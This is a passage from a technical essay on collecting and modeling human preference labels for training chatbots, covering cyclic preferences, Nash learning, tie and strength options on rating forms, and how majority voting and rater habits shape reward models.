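This version has no room for Response C. With two numbers, a response can beat only responses that lie within half a turn in one direction, and A, B and D surround the center. Longer lists solve this particular case. But Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that for any fixed length there is some cycle for which the general preference model can't also represent a response that beats all its members. Their hybrid model adds an ordinary score to each response:

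s(i, j) = (ri − rj) + cyclic score for i and j

A high enough r lets Response C beat the other three, while the cyclic part describes how those three compare.

Zhang and colleagues tested the general preference model on four datasets they built to contain cycles among qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. On new pairs from the same data, the model predicted the winner 100% of the time, compared with 50.0% to 62.9% for a Bradley-Terry model. The test confirmed that the model can learn cycles, but it did not measure how often real labels contain them.

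On RewardBench, the average rose from 74.85% to 82.29% for a 2-billion-parameter model, but only from 90.56% to 91.90% for an 8-billion-parameter model. RewardBench tests one pair at a time, so we can't tell from these scores whether the improvement came from representing cycles or from greater flexibility in general.

The trained chatbots improved less clearly. Zhang and colleagues compared the two kinds of preference model in four training setups on AlpacaEval 2. After three rounds, chatbots trained with the general preference model had win rates 0.7 to 4.1 points higher. But they also wrote longer answers, and their length-corrected scores were 1.4 to 4.5 points lower. Huang and colleagues report that their hybrid outperforms both earlier models on RewardBench 2, a later benchmark, by 1.23% in the example they highlight.

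### Nash learning

A developer who has a model of cyclic preferences still needs a training goal, because there may be no highest-scoring response to aim for. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, replace the highest score with a chatbot that no other chatbot beats. Let π be a policy, meaning the probabilities with which a chatbot gives each possible response. Let P(π beats π′) be the probability that a rater prefers a response drawn from π to one drawn from π′. The goal is

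the π that maximizes the minimum, over all π′, of P(π beats π′)

In game theory, this solution is a Nash equilibrium. Suppose only A, B and D are available and each wins its favorable comparison 67% of the time. A chatbot that always gives B loses 67% of the time to one that always gives D. A chatbot that gives each response a third of the time wins half of its comparisons against any opponent. Voting theorists have a similar idea, the maximal lottery, which *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) presents as a way to avoid breaking a cycle arbitrarily.

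If Response C is available and beats the others, the equilibrium is to always give C. Liu and colleagues prove that, when there are no exact ties, the equilibrium is a single response only if that response is a Condorcet winner.

Munos and colleagues argue that a mixture is fairer when people disagree. In their example, three almost equally common types of people prefer different responses. A tiny change in the proportions switches the reward-maximizing policy from always giving one response to always giving another, while the Nash mixture barely changes. The argument is persuasive for requests such as writing a poem. For the rings question, mixing would mean giving some users the Kepler error and others a list without Jupiter, which serves nobody's values.

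In practice, training also penalizes distance from the starting model, so reward-based chatbots don't always settle on one response either. During Nash learning, the chatbot and an alternative policy each generate a response, and the preference model's comparison of the two serves as the reward. The alternative policy is a blend of the current chatbot and its starting version, or an average of past versions.

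The researchers tested the method on summaries, with the language model PaLM 2 Large as the judge. The best version won 59.8% of its comparisons with a model trained by ordinary RLHF. Other versions did worse, and one won only 28.4%. The researchers caution that the experiment doesn't establish that their method is better, since the two methods used different preference models and neither was fully tuned. The experiment also doesn't show whether preferences among the summaries formed any cycles.

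Cycles can also make repeated training unstable. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that if each round draws its pairs mostly from the latest chatbot, a cycle can keep the chatbot moving from one response to the next without settling. Keeping the chatbot closer to a fixed starting model reduces the risk. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) identifies a possible instability in a simple form of Nash learning and proposes a stabilized version.

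### When ignoring cycles is reasonable

If cycles are rare, a single score per response takes less work, is easier to check and is probably accurate enough. The designers' data support this, since even judgments of taste had a weak common ordering. *TASTE* recommends training a single Bradley-Terry or similar model on the share of raters who preferred each image, rather than training separate models for different groups.

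Where a cycle occurs matters more than how often it occurs. A cycle among A, B and D does little harm if the chatbot can produce Response C. Developers can help it do so by having raters write or edit a better response, which costs less than changing the training method.

Guidelines can also remove cycles that come from switching attributes. If accuracy always comes first and completeness second, every rater who follows the rule ranks the responses A, D, B. But the labels then no longer show that some raters cared more about completeness or clarity. That loss is small for a factual question and larger for a request where people reasonably want different things.

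Before choosing a method, a developer can collect repeated labels from identified raters on a few hundred prompts, each with three or more strong responses. These labels would show whether cycles persist among the responses the chatbot is most likely to give. If the cycles disappear on relabeling, extra labels are enough. If they persist among the best responses, the general preference model or Nash learning could be worth the extra complexity.

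## Choosing between forced choice, a tie option and a strength scale

Labels can contain only the answers that the form allowed. Suppose a rater finds Responses A and B incomparable. Each common format turns that judgment into a different label:

| Format | What this rater can record for Responses A and B | What the label leaves out | Common misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | "A" or "B" | That the pick was arbitrary | Picking by position, length or habit |
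| Winner or tie | "Tie" | That the responses are unequal | Pressing "tie" to avoid a hard comparison |
| Strengths without a tie | "A slightly better" or "B slightly better" | Whether the difference is small or just hard to weigh | Staying in one part of the scale |
| Strengths with a tie | "Tie" or either slight preference | Why the rater had no clear winner | Treating "slightly better" as a second tie button |

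The formats differ little on easy pairs. For example, Response C dominates Response B, so an informed rater will pick C in any format. The format matters for pairs without a clear winner, and published protocols handle those in opposite ways.

### What published protocols allow

The InstructGPT team encouraged raters to call a tie when two outputs seemed similar in quality. NVIDIA's team left out the tie option in HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference to discourage neutral answers.

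In MultiPref, a public dataset with four labels per pair, 227 crowd workers could call one response clearly or slightly better, or call a tie (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025, *ResponseRank*). About 26% of the labels are ties. For Llama 3, Meta's raters chose among four levels of preference strength. According to Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, training then treated the two strongest levels as the same and discarded the other two.

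Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors write a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote. Its four voting options include a tie and "both are bad" (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). Model raters get similar options in their prompts, as in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025).

| Protocol | Ways to name a winner | Ways to name none |
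|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Ranking | Tie, encouraged |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, HelpSteer3-Preference | Slightly better, better, much better | Neither valid |
| MultiPref | Slightly better, clearly better | Tie |
| Llama 3 | Marginally, slightly, plain and significantly better | None listed |
| Chatbot Arena | Better | Tie, or both are bad |
| Prompt in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* | Includes "significantly better" | "Tie, relatively the same" |

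The wording of the options can exclude a rater's actual view. If a model judges A and B incomparable, "relatively the same" is inaccurate but is the closest option available.

The HelpSteer3-Preference guidelines also tell raters who think two responses are tied to slightly prefer the shorter one, which in the rings question is Response A. A label of "A slightly better" could therefore come from a rater who cares about accuracy or from one who saw no winner and followed the tie rule. The rule makes picks in ties consistent, but it also records a preference for brevity that the rater may not have. Wang and colleagues were stricter with model raters, requiring them to rank one response above the other even if both got the same helpfulness score.

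### What happens without a tie button

HelpSteer2-Preference had ties even though its raters had no tie option. Three to five raters usually labeled each pair on a scale from −3 to 3 with no zero. Wang and colleagues averaged the three labels closest to one another and rounded the result. They dropped the 10% of pairs in which those three labels were more than two points apart. Of the rest, 22% had an average that rounded to zero, and they left these out of training too.

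Raters couldn't choose zero, and the labels could be at most two points apart, so such an average means that at least one rater slightly preferred the first response and at least one slightly preferred the second. Stronger disagreements, such as "A better" against "B better", were among the 10% that the team had already removed. With forced choice, the team therefore needed several labels per pair to identify the pairs without winners, and those labels don't show whether raters found the responses equal or hard to compare.

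Agreement beyond chance was 0.489 before filtering and rose to 0.878 after the team dropped outlying labels and both groups of pairs.

Some raters may also have chosen by position when they were unsure. The response shown second won 41.6% of pairs and the one shown first won 36.5%. Most of that gap came from "slightly better" labels, where the second response led 18.5% to 14.8%. Wang and colleagues caution that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, so we can't be sure that raters favored the later position.

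### Experiments in which people may decline

Consumer researchers have studied the same design question. In experiments Ravi Dhar reported in 1997, people could choose a product or choose nothing, and they chose nothing more often when the products were close in attractiveness. Adding a second attractive product to a set that already had one made choosing nothing more common, while adding an inferior product made it less common. Raters would presumably behave the same way, declining more often on A and B than on B and C.

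Dhar and Itamar Simonson then compared forced choices with choices that included a "none" option, in *The Effect of Forced Choice on Choice* (2003). The "none" option drew more choices away from products that people pick when they are unsure, such as a compromise between two extremes or a product that is average in every respect. If raters behave like these shoppers, forced choice will give extra wins to bland responses that do nothing very well or very badly. This is a guess, because rating responses is a different task from choosing products, but a developer could test it by showing raters the same pairs with and without a way to decline.

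Economists have also let people decline to rank options. In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (2022), Kirby Nielsen and Luca Rigotti asked people to rank gambles and allowed them to leave some unranked. About 40% of participants left some unranked, though not often, and participants made more inconsistent choices when forced to choose. In *Choice, Deferral, and Consistency* (2022), Miguel Costa-Gomes and colleagues offered participants real goods. Some had to choose, while others could pay a small fee to put off the decision. Those who could defer made more consistent choices.

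Some of that improvement is expected, since people who skip hard choices are judged only on the easier ones. Still, the result supports letting raters defer, because a pick that a person would not repeat adds noise to the labels. The fee is also relevant to form design because it kept deferral from being the easiest answer, which was the NVIDIA team's concern about ties.

### Ties and "both are bad" in chatbot arenas

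Chatbot Arena added its "both are bad" button on April 29, 2023. From May 2023 to August 2024, 18.7% of votes were ties and 17.0% were "both are bad". To check whether use of the two options changes in the same way over time, Chen and colleagues compared logged votes on the same pairs of models, counting only models whose versions had not changed.

The share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, while the share of ties stayed flat. Across fourteen pairs that voters judged often in both years, the "both are bad" share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, with an increase in every pair. In 2024, voters who picked a winner chose the stronger model about as often at the end of the period as at the start. Chen and colleagues conclude that voters' standards rose as better models became familiar. Harder prompts could explain part of the trend, but adjusting for the recorded features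 of the prompts and conversations lowered it only to 1.57 points a month.

A tie vote compares the responses with each other, while a "both are bad" vote compares them with the voter's own standard, which can change over time. The standard behind the neither-valid label may also change, so batches collected a year apart may not be comparable. Developers can repeat some pairs unchanged in every batch to measure the shift. When Chen and colleagues used votes on other models' pairs to correct each model's trend, the average rise fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

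Even when a form separates ties from "both are bad" votes, scoring can treat them the same. In older ranking code quoted in the forum thread *Human level representation?*, either vote counted as half a win for each model.

Ties in arenas also have more than one cause. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), the median tie rate was 11.4% across pairs of Chatbot Arena models with enough votes and 21.1% among closely matched models, so some ties reflect real closeness. But the correlation between the tie rate and the winner's margin was −0.575, which leaves about two-thirds of the variation in tie rates unexplained. Hard or subjective prompts may account for some of it, since voters who can't judge an answer have no "unsure" button.

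*RSI Arena* (2026), which ran for four days at a research conference and online, offered the same four voting options. After removing 23% of the votes, mainly because people had not taken enough time to read both answers, the organizers counted 1,003 votes for a winner, 159 ties and 129 votes for "both are bad". Changing the voting options would not stop people from voting too quickly.

### What "slightly better" can mean

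A strength scale seems to solve the problem, since a rater who hesitates can choose the weakest label. But "slightly better" has at least three meanings:

| Meaning | Example | What would happen next |
|---|---|---|
| The difference is small | Response B against a copy of B with a typo | Other raters would agree, and the difference would stay small |
| The rater has low confidence | Response C against Response B, for a rater who half remembers Huygens | Looking up the name would make the preference stronger |
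| Large differences nearly cancel out | Response B against Response A | Raters with slightly different priorities would choose A |

In the earlier ratings for the rings question, two large differences produce a small overall one. With a weight of 0.55 on accuracy, B gains 1.35 points from its lead in completeness and loses 1.10 from its error, so it leads by 0.25. Raters might put a response the same 0.25 points ahead of a copy of it with a typo. Both pairs would get the same label, although people would argue only about the rings question.

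In the HelpSteer3-Preference guidelines, "slightly better" has two of these meanings. Raters should choose it when the difference is minor or a matter of personal preference. The guidelines also tie the labels to the gap between the two helpfulness ratings, but the ranges overlap, so a one-point gap allows either "slightly better" or "better". One example for "much better", the strongest label, is a response that follows all the instructions when the other doesn't. A rater could therefore label B "much better" because it addresses all three questions.

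Kaufmann and colleagues tested whether the labels carry useful information by training reward models on MultiPref with different signals of preference strength and evaluating them on RewardBench 2. Using the raters' own "slight" and "clear" labels improved accuracy by 0.6 points over ordinary training, a gain that could be due to chance. Using agreement among the four raters improved it by 3.0 points. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that self-reported strength is noisy, and that their method could use the labels only where a rater had given both kinds. The ambiguity of "slightly" may contribute to the noise, though the experiment can't isolate its effect.

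### Defining it as "75% of people would prefer this response"

Liu, Pan and colleagues propose defining the vague labels with numbers. Under their guideline, "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would think this response is better, and "slightly worse" means that 25% would. On a five-point scale, the labels become 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The proposal assumes that the average label for a pair equals the share of people who prefer the first response.

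The definition gives raters a common question to answer, and developers can use the number directly in training. But it changes what the label measures, from how much better a response is to how many people would prefer it. Nearly everyone would prefer A+, the slightly improved version of the bare list, to A, if only a little, so the rater should now choose "better", the strongest label.

The definition gives incomparable pairs a correct label, but that label doesn't record the conflict between accuracy and completeness. In the earlier group, whose weights on accuracy ran from 0.5 to 0.7, half the raters chose A, so the correct label for A and B is "same", as it would be for two copies of B. If the weights were spread evenly from 0.45 to 0.65, 75% would choose B, and the correct label would be "B slightly better".

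The new wording can hide disagreement that ordinary labels reveal. If four raters each report their own view, three might choose B and one A, and the developer sees the split. If all four correctly forecast that 75% of people would choose B, they give the same label and the pair looks uncontroversial.

Raters also need to know which people the guideline means. Someone who doesn't know who first described the ring will see nothing wrong with B, so perhaps 90% of the public would prefer it. A rater who does know would have to predict that mistaken preference. The guideline would work better if it said "75% of people who had checked the facts", although raters would then have to imagine a group that nobody has surveyed.

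Liu and colleagues offer the wording as a suggestion, and their two experiments test training methods, not whether people can make such forecasts reliably. The definition is better than "slightly" for a developer who wants to predict popularity, but a developer who wants to find incomparable pairs would also need to ask labelers about the reason.

### Two vendors, one scale

Raters can also use the same scale in different ways. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Scale AI managed the raters for general, science and coding prompts, and a firm called Translated managed those for other languages. In all three of Scale AI's subsets, the combined preferences peaked near "better" in each direction. In Translated's subset, they had a single peak in the middle, where some raters slightly preferred one response and others slightly preferred the other.

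Wang and colleagues give two possible explanations. Scale AI may have trained its raters, deliberately or not, to make stronger judgments. Or the prompts in other languages may have been easier, so that the responses differed less. These prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of older ChatGPT conversations, as did the prompts for HelpSteer2-Preference. Putting the datasets side by side shows that neither explanation is enough:

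| Labels | Vendor | Source of prompts | Where preferences peaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3-Preference, general and science | Scale AI | WildChat, a newer collection | Near "better" on both sides |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, coding | Scale AI | ShareGPT | Near "better" on both sides |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, other languages | Translated | ShareGPT | The middle |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Scale AI | ShareGPT | The middle |

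Both patterns appeared among Scale AI's raters and among prompts from ShareGPT. The type of task probably matters too, since a program that fails to run can settle a comparison. To separate these causes, a developer would have to give the same pairs to both vendors. This is worth doing at the start of any project with two vendors, because otherwise one vendor's "slightly better" may mean the same as the other's "better".

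### Models that may answer "unknown"

When the rater is a model, adding an "unknown" option can cause new errors. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) tested four models from 2025 on questions about a person's preferences. The models read a list of statements such as "item 4 is preferred to item 9" and then said which of two items the person preferred, so they were not judging chatbot responses. The answer followed from the list only when a chain of statements connected the two items, and was otherwise unknown.

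The researchers asked each question in an open format and as multiple choice, with "not enough information to decide" among the options. With 150 statements about 100 items, the share of correct answers was:

| Model | Incomparable items, open | Incomparable items, with the option | Comparable items, open | Comparable items, with the option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 33% |
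| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 100% | 17% | 10% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 100% | 23% | 10% |

With the option, all four models recognized every incomparable pair. On comparable pairs, Claude's accuracy fell from 100% to a third. GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B already had low accuracy and got only a few more of the 30 questions wrong. Gemini was unaffected. Adding the option also involved switching to multiple choice, which may partly explain the drop. The comparable items were also hard because they required following a long chain of statements. On simpler tasks with complete rankings, the models rarely claimed that an answerable question had no answer.

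A second task resembles a differently flawed pair more closely. The models read one person's ranking of single items and had to say which of two bundles that person would prefer. In some pairs, neither bundle was better item by item. Even when the prompt allowed "can't decide", the models gave that answer at most 20% of the time. They nearly always chose the bundle with the highest-ranked item, and few said that this was an assumption. A model rater could likewise assume that accuracy matters most when comparing A and B, without saying so.

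Hosseini and colleagues show that developers need to test an "unknown" option on both comparable and incomparable pairs. A test on incomparable pairs alone would have made Claude look perfect with the option and useless without it. Newer models, or any model comparing actual responses, may behave differently.

### A form with reason codes

These results favor a form that lets raters decline to name a winner, but also asks them why:

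1. Which response is better: A, B, or no winner?
2. If there is no winner, what is the reason?

| Reason | When to choose it | What the developer does with the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | Either response would serve the user as well, and a small improvement to one would settle it | Records a tie |
| Unsure | One response may be better, but the rater lacks a fact or a skill needed to tell | Sends it to someone who can check |
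| Conflicting | The rater knows the facts, and each response is better in a way that matters | Applies a rule about priorities, writes one, or records the conflict |
| Neither valid | Both responses are too bad for a winner to be worth naming | Has someone write a better response, or keeps the rejection |

Raters who answer "unsure" should say what they would need to know, and those who answer "conflicting" should say what each response does better. For the rings question, the "conflicting" note would read "A: accuracy, B: completeness", which shows the developer which priority is missing from the guidelines. The effort of writing a note also works like the small fee in the experiment on deferral. Writing one should take about as much effort as explaining a winner, because raters will pick arbitrary winners if declining takes much longer.

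A few pairs with a known answer, such as Response C over Response B, will show whether raters overuse the "conflicting" option. Someone who often chooses it on such pairs has misunderstood the form or is avoiding work. Reason codes can't identify raters who have no formed preference, since they may not realize it, so finding them still requires showing raters the same pairs more than once. The form is a proposal, so a developer should first try it on a few hundred pairs alongside forced choice.

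The extra time is easy to estimate. Suppose a comparison takes four minutes, including checking facts, and a quarter of pairs have no winner, close to the share of ties in MultiPref. With rough guesses for the time each question takes:

| Addition | Time and where it applies | Increase in labeling time |
|---|---|---|
| Reason code | 10 seconds on pairs without a winner | 1% |
| Note on the missing fact or the conflict | 30 seconds on pairs without a winner | 3% |
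| Strength, slight or clear | 5 seconds on pairs with a winner | 2% |
| Written explanation of 10 to 50 words | 15 to 75 seconds on every pair | 6% to 31% |
| Accuracy and completeness ratings for both responses | 80 seconds on every pair | 33% |
| Another rater | Four minutes on every pair | 100% |

Asking raters how strong their preference is takes little extra work, but the MultiPref results suggest that it adds little information. Agreement among raters was more informative, but measuring it took four labels per pair. Extra questions can also make other data, such as response times, less useful. Kaufmann and colleagues found that response times in MultiPref did not help estimate preference strength, perhaps because raters spent part of that time on the additional questions.

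The biggest drawback of letting raters decline to choose is that some pairs have no winner. If a quarter of pairs have none, a developer who needs 30,000 winners must collect 40,000 pairs. Forced choice has the same drawback if the developer later filters out unclear pairs. After its two filters, the HelpSteer2-Preference team had winners for only about 70% of its pairs.

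## What forced choices do to a reward model

When a form requires a choice, raters who think neither response is better still pick one, and the reward model has to fit their picks. What the model learns depends on how those raters split and on how the developer handles their disagreement before training.

### The gap that a split vote produces

Suppose a share p of raters chooses Response A over Response B, and let g be the reward gap, rA − rB. The Bradley-Terry model predicts that a share σ(g) = 1 / (1 + exp(−g)) will choose A. Averaged over the raters, the training error is

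L(g) = −p × log σ(g) − (1 − p) × log(1 − σ(g))

The slope of this curve is σ(g) − p. As the gap widens, the error falls while the model predicts too few votes for A and rises once it predicts too many. It is lowest where σ(g) = p, which gives

g = log(p / (1 − p))

using natural logarithms. An even split gives a gap of 0, a 60 to 40 split gives 0.41, and a 95 to 5 split gives 2.94.

Raters who pick at random will split about evenly, so the best-fitting reward gap for their pairs is 0. That is correct when the two responses are equally good, and forcing a choice then only adds some noise. The noise is large on any one pair. If four raters each toss a coin, one response will lead by at least 3 to 1 in 62.5% of cases. But the noise averages out over thousands of similar pairs.

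Even an accurate reward gap g can make the chatbot strongly favor one response. In the formula for the best possible chatbot, the odds of giving A instead of B are the starting odds multiplied by exp(g / β), where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. With β = 0.1 and equal starting odds, a 60 to 40 split among raters becomes odds of 58 to 1. When choosing between the two, the chatbot would give less than 2 percent of users the response that 40 percent of raters preferred.

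### Why majority labels widen the gap

Many developers collect several labels per pair and keep only the majority choice. The error for a single pair is then −log σ(g), which keeps falling as the gap g between the two scores widens. It is 0.69 at a gap of 0, 0.05 at a gap of 3 and 0.007 at a gap of 5. A 3 to 2 vote therefore pushes the scores apart in the same way as a unanimous one, until training ends or the effect of other pairs stops them.

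In practice, a reward model sees many pairs that resemble one another, and the majority won't favor the same kind of response every time. If each rater has a 60% chance of preferring the fuller answer, a panel of five will favor it in 68% of such pairs, so the model learns a gap of 0.77 instead of 0.41. The inflation grows with the size of the panel:

| Share of raters who prefer one kind of response | Gap if the developer keeps every label | Majority of three | Majority of five |
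|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 1.29 | 1.64 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 3.55 | 4.75 |

The usual defense of majority labels is that noise averages out when many raters judge each pair, which is correct when the pair has a right answer. Suppose each rater has a 70% chance of noticing that Response B credits the wrong astronomer and so preferring Response C. A majority of five will then prefer C 84% of the time, and the developer wants this wider gap between the two responses.

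The defense fails for a pair like A and B, where informed raters disagree because they have different priorities. Adding raters measures their disagreement more precisely, but taking the majority removes it from the data. Keeping every label avoids the inflation and still benefits from a large panel, because more labels only bring the observed split closer to the true p.

### When raters settle hard pairs by a cue

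Raters who can't find a winner may not pick at random. If they fall back on length and choose the longer response 70% of the time, the reward gap that best fits their labels is log(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85, in favor of the longer response. The reward model then learns a preference for length that comes from how raters handle hard comparisons, and it will apply that preference to every response it scores.

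The effect is weaker but persists when only some pairs are hard. Suppose a quarter of the pairs are hard, raters settle these by length in the same way, and length doesn't affect their choices on the rest. The longer response then wins 55% of the time overall. A reward model that doesn't distinguish hard pairs from easy ones would learn a reward gap of 0.20 in favor of the longer response. With β = 0.1, the trained chatbot would be about seven times as likely to give the longer of two otherwise equal answers.

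Adding raters doesn't help, because they share the habit. Taking the majority vote of five raters raises the gap on the hard pairs from 0.85 to 1.64. A written tie rule has an even stronger effect. If every rater followed the HelpSteer3-Preference rule of slightly preferring the shorter response in a tie, nothing in those labels would limit the reward for brevity.

Position is a less dangerous cue. A reward model scores each response separately, so it cannot learn that raters prefer whichever response they read last. If the order is random, this habit only pulls the gaps between scores toward 0. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the response shown second won slightly more often, but Wang and colleagues considered this bias too small to matter much. They cite far larger position effects, of 25% to 75%, for GPT-4 and Claude as raters.

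### How often raters disagree, and about what

The derivation matters only if raters often disagree on real pairs. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two public datasets whose creators let them release every individual label. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000, including those its creators had removed for high disagreement. HelpSteer2 raters scored each response separately, so the researchers treated a one-point difference as a slight preference and a larger one as a significant preference.

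One study called a pair contested if raters favored different responses and at least one preference was more than slight. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were contested. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one rater who significantly preferred it.

The researchers drew up a list of causes from 100 contested pairs in each dataset. Three of them then sorted 50 more from each and agreed moderately well, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. A pair could have several causes:

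| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical depth | 10% | 10% |
| Errors, including made-up facts | 14% | 24% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
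| One response refuses and the other complies | 5% | 4% |
| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from differing preferences and little from mistakes. They found that length, complexity, unclear prompts or similar factors had some influence in more than 75% of the contested pairs. This also qualifies the worry about length as a cue, because individual raters often want different lengths, even though earlier work found that raters favor longer responses overall.

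The sorting is weaker evidence for this conclusion than it appears from the counts. The researchers could see that two responses differed in length, but not whether the raters disagreed because of it. They sorted only contested pairs, and pairs with a clear winner presumably often differ in length too. The list also has no entry for omissions. Responses A and B would probably count under both "errors" and "length", although the differences between them are two unanswered questions and a wrong name.

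According to the paper, raters disagree about errors because some people miss them and others notice them but disagree about how much they matter. Looking up Huygens settles the first kind of disagreement, but the second requires a decision about priorities.

### Reward models are decisive about contested pairs

Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models on each dataset, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and tested them on 500 withheld pairs. One kind used the Bradley-Terry model. Another, trained on HelpSteer2 only, predicted each response's score on the five-point scale. The table gives the average difference between the two predicted scores for the second kind, trained on combined labels:

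| Type of HelpSteer2 pair | Average difference in predicted score |
|---|---|
| Raters agreed on a winner | 1.57 |
| Contested | 1.22 |
| Contested, with significant preferences on both sides | 1.34 |
| Most raters saw a tie | 0.86 |

The gap between the reward model's scores for two responses was 85% as large in the most contested pairs as in the pairs raters agreed on. The scores also differed by more than 0.8 points when most raters considered the responses equal.

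The Bradley-Terry models show the inflation that the derivation predicts. On MultiPref pairs with an agreed winner, the model trained on majority labels gave the response it scored higher an average probability of 0.79, while the one trained on every label gave 0.67. These correspond to reward gaps of about 1.3 and 0.7. On agreed ties, the average probabilities were 0.66 and 0.58. A larger public model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, averaged 0.76 on those ties. Because these averages are always for the response the model scored higher, they can't fall below 0.50, and some excess on ties is unavoidable.

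Keeping every label made the models less confident in general, but it didn't help them identify the pairs people disagree on. With a small reward gap as the sign of disagreement, Bradley-Terry models trained on all labels had an AUROC of 0.438 on MultiPref and 0.489 on HelpSteer2. AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen contested pair above a randomly chosen agreed one, so guessing scores 0.5.

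This doesn't contradict the formula, which assigns a gap of 0 to an even split, because the formula describes a pair that the model can fit by itself, with many labels. On a new pair, the model has to judge from the text alone whether people would be divided, and a score that rises with quality contains little information about that. The model should also predict a small gap for two nearly identical responses, even though people aren't divided over them.

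Language models used as raters have the same weakness. With a prompt from Chatbot Arena that allows ties, a model rater named a winner in 73.8% of MultiPref pairs where human raters disagreed and 73.1% of pairs where they agreed. When the human raters disagreed about a refusal, the model favored the response that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. The researchers also identified the 50 prompts most likely to divide people in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests judged by a model. For 21 of these prompts, some chatbots complied and others refused, and the model rater preferred compliance every time. A chatbot designed to refuse whenever a reasonable person might object would therefore lose points for following its developer's policy.

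### Predicting a range of scores

As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose a distributional reward model, which predicts a range of scores for each response. It outputs a mean, for how good raters find the response on average, and a spread, for how much they differ. The difference between two responses' scores also has a range, which the researchers divide into labels. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and more than 1.5 as a significant one.

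With invented numbers, the model can distinguish two pairs to which a single score would assign the same gap of 0. Assume that the difference follows a normal distribution with an average of 0 in both cases:

| Predicted label | Response B and a near copy of B (spread 0.2) | Response A and Response B (spread 2) |
|---|---|---|
| First response significantly better | 0% | 23% |
| First response slightly better | 1% | 17% |
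| Tie | 99% | 20% |
| Second response slightly better | 1% | 17% |
| Second response significantly better | 0% | 23% |

Training adjusts the means and spreads until the predicted shares match the raters' labels, including ties. The developer flags a pair as contested when the means are close and the spreads are large. A variant for HelpSteer2 predicts how many raters will give each of the five scores, and treats a response as divisive if it is likely to receive both the lowest and highest scores.

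| Reward model | MultiPref: picks the preferred response | MultiPref: detects contested pairs (AUROC) | HelpSteer2: picks the preferred response | HelpSteer2: detects contested pairs (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and spread | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Five-score variant | Not tested | Not tested | 65.9% | 0.648 |

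The best detector in each dataset beats the best Bradley-Terry model by 0.16. The mean-and-spread model achieves this without losing accuracy. An older version of the idea, which ignored ties and the difference between slight and significant preferences, scored 0.549 and 0.573 at detection and picked the preferred response only 53.3% and 57.4% of the time. The method therefore seems to work partly because its labels record more than a winner, though the older version differed in other ways too.

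An AUROC of 0.65 is still weak, since the detector ranks the wrong pair higher about a third of the time. That is good enough for choosing which pairs to send to more raters, but not for deleting pairs automatically.

A normal distribution has a single peak, so it fits poorly when a group clusters around two opposite views. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, avoid this with a technique from image generation. Their model refines random noise into a score. Running it 32 times with fresh noise gives 32 scores, which can fall into several clusters.

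In a count using the same two datasets, raters took opposite sides in 45.64% of MultiPref pairs. The count includes slight preferences, which is why it is higher than 39%. For 42% of HelpSteer2 responses, raters' correctness scores were at least two points apart, close to the 43% for helpfulness, even though facts should be easier to agree on. The correctness scale also covers completeness, so raters may have agreed on the facts but differed over how much an omission mattered.

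The model's scores fell into separate clusters for 37.6% of responses whose helpfulness ratings were within a point of each other, and for 63.2% of those with both low and high ratings. The clusters therefore track disagreement among raters, but they also appear for many responses on which raters nearly agreed. When the developers used the model's uncertainty to skip the 30% of comparisons where its scores overlapped most, its accuracy on the rest rose by 4.6 to 7.3 points on RMB, a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness.

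### What developers throw away

The more common response to contested pairs is to remove them. Ouyang and colleagues dropped ties when training their reward model. Dropping ties can make very different groups look alike. If 60% of raters choose A and 40% choose B, the reward gap is 0.41. If 30% choose A, 20% choose B and half call a tie, the gap without the ties is also 0.41, even though most of the second group doesn't prefer A. Some training formulas avoid this by keeping the ties.

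For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues removed a pair if its three closest labels were more than two points apart or had an average that rounded to zero. Applied to Responses A and B, with negative numbers for A and positive ones for B, the procedure would treat possible sets of labels like this:

| Labels from the raters | Three closest labels | Result |
|---|---|---|
| −3, −1, 2, 3 | −1, 2, 3 | Removed, because the labels are four points apart |
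| −1, −1, 1 | −1, −1, 1 | Removed, because the average rounds to zero |
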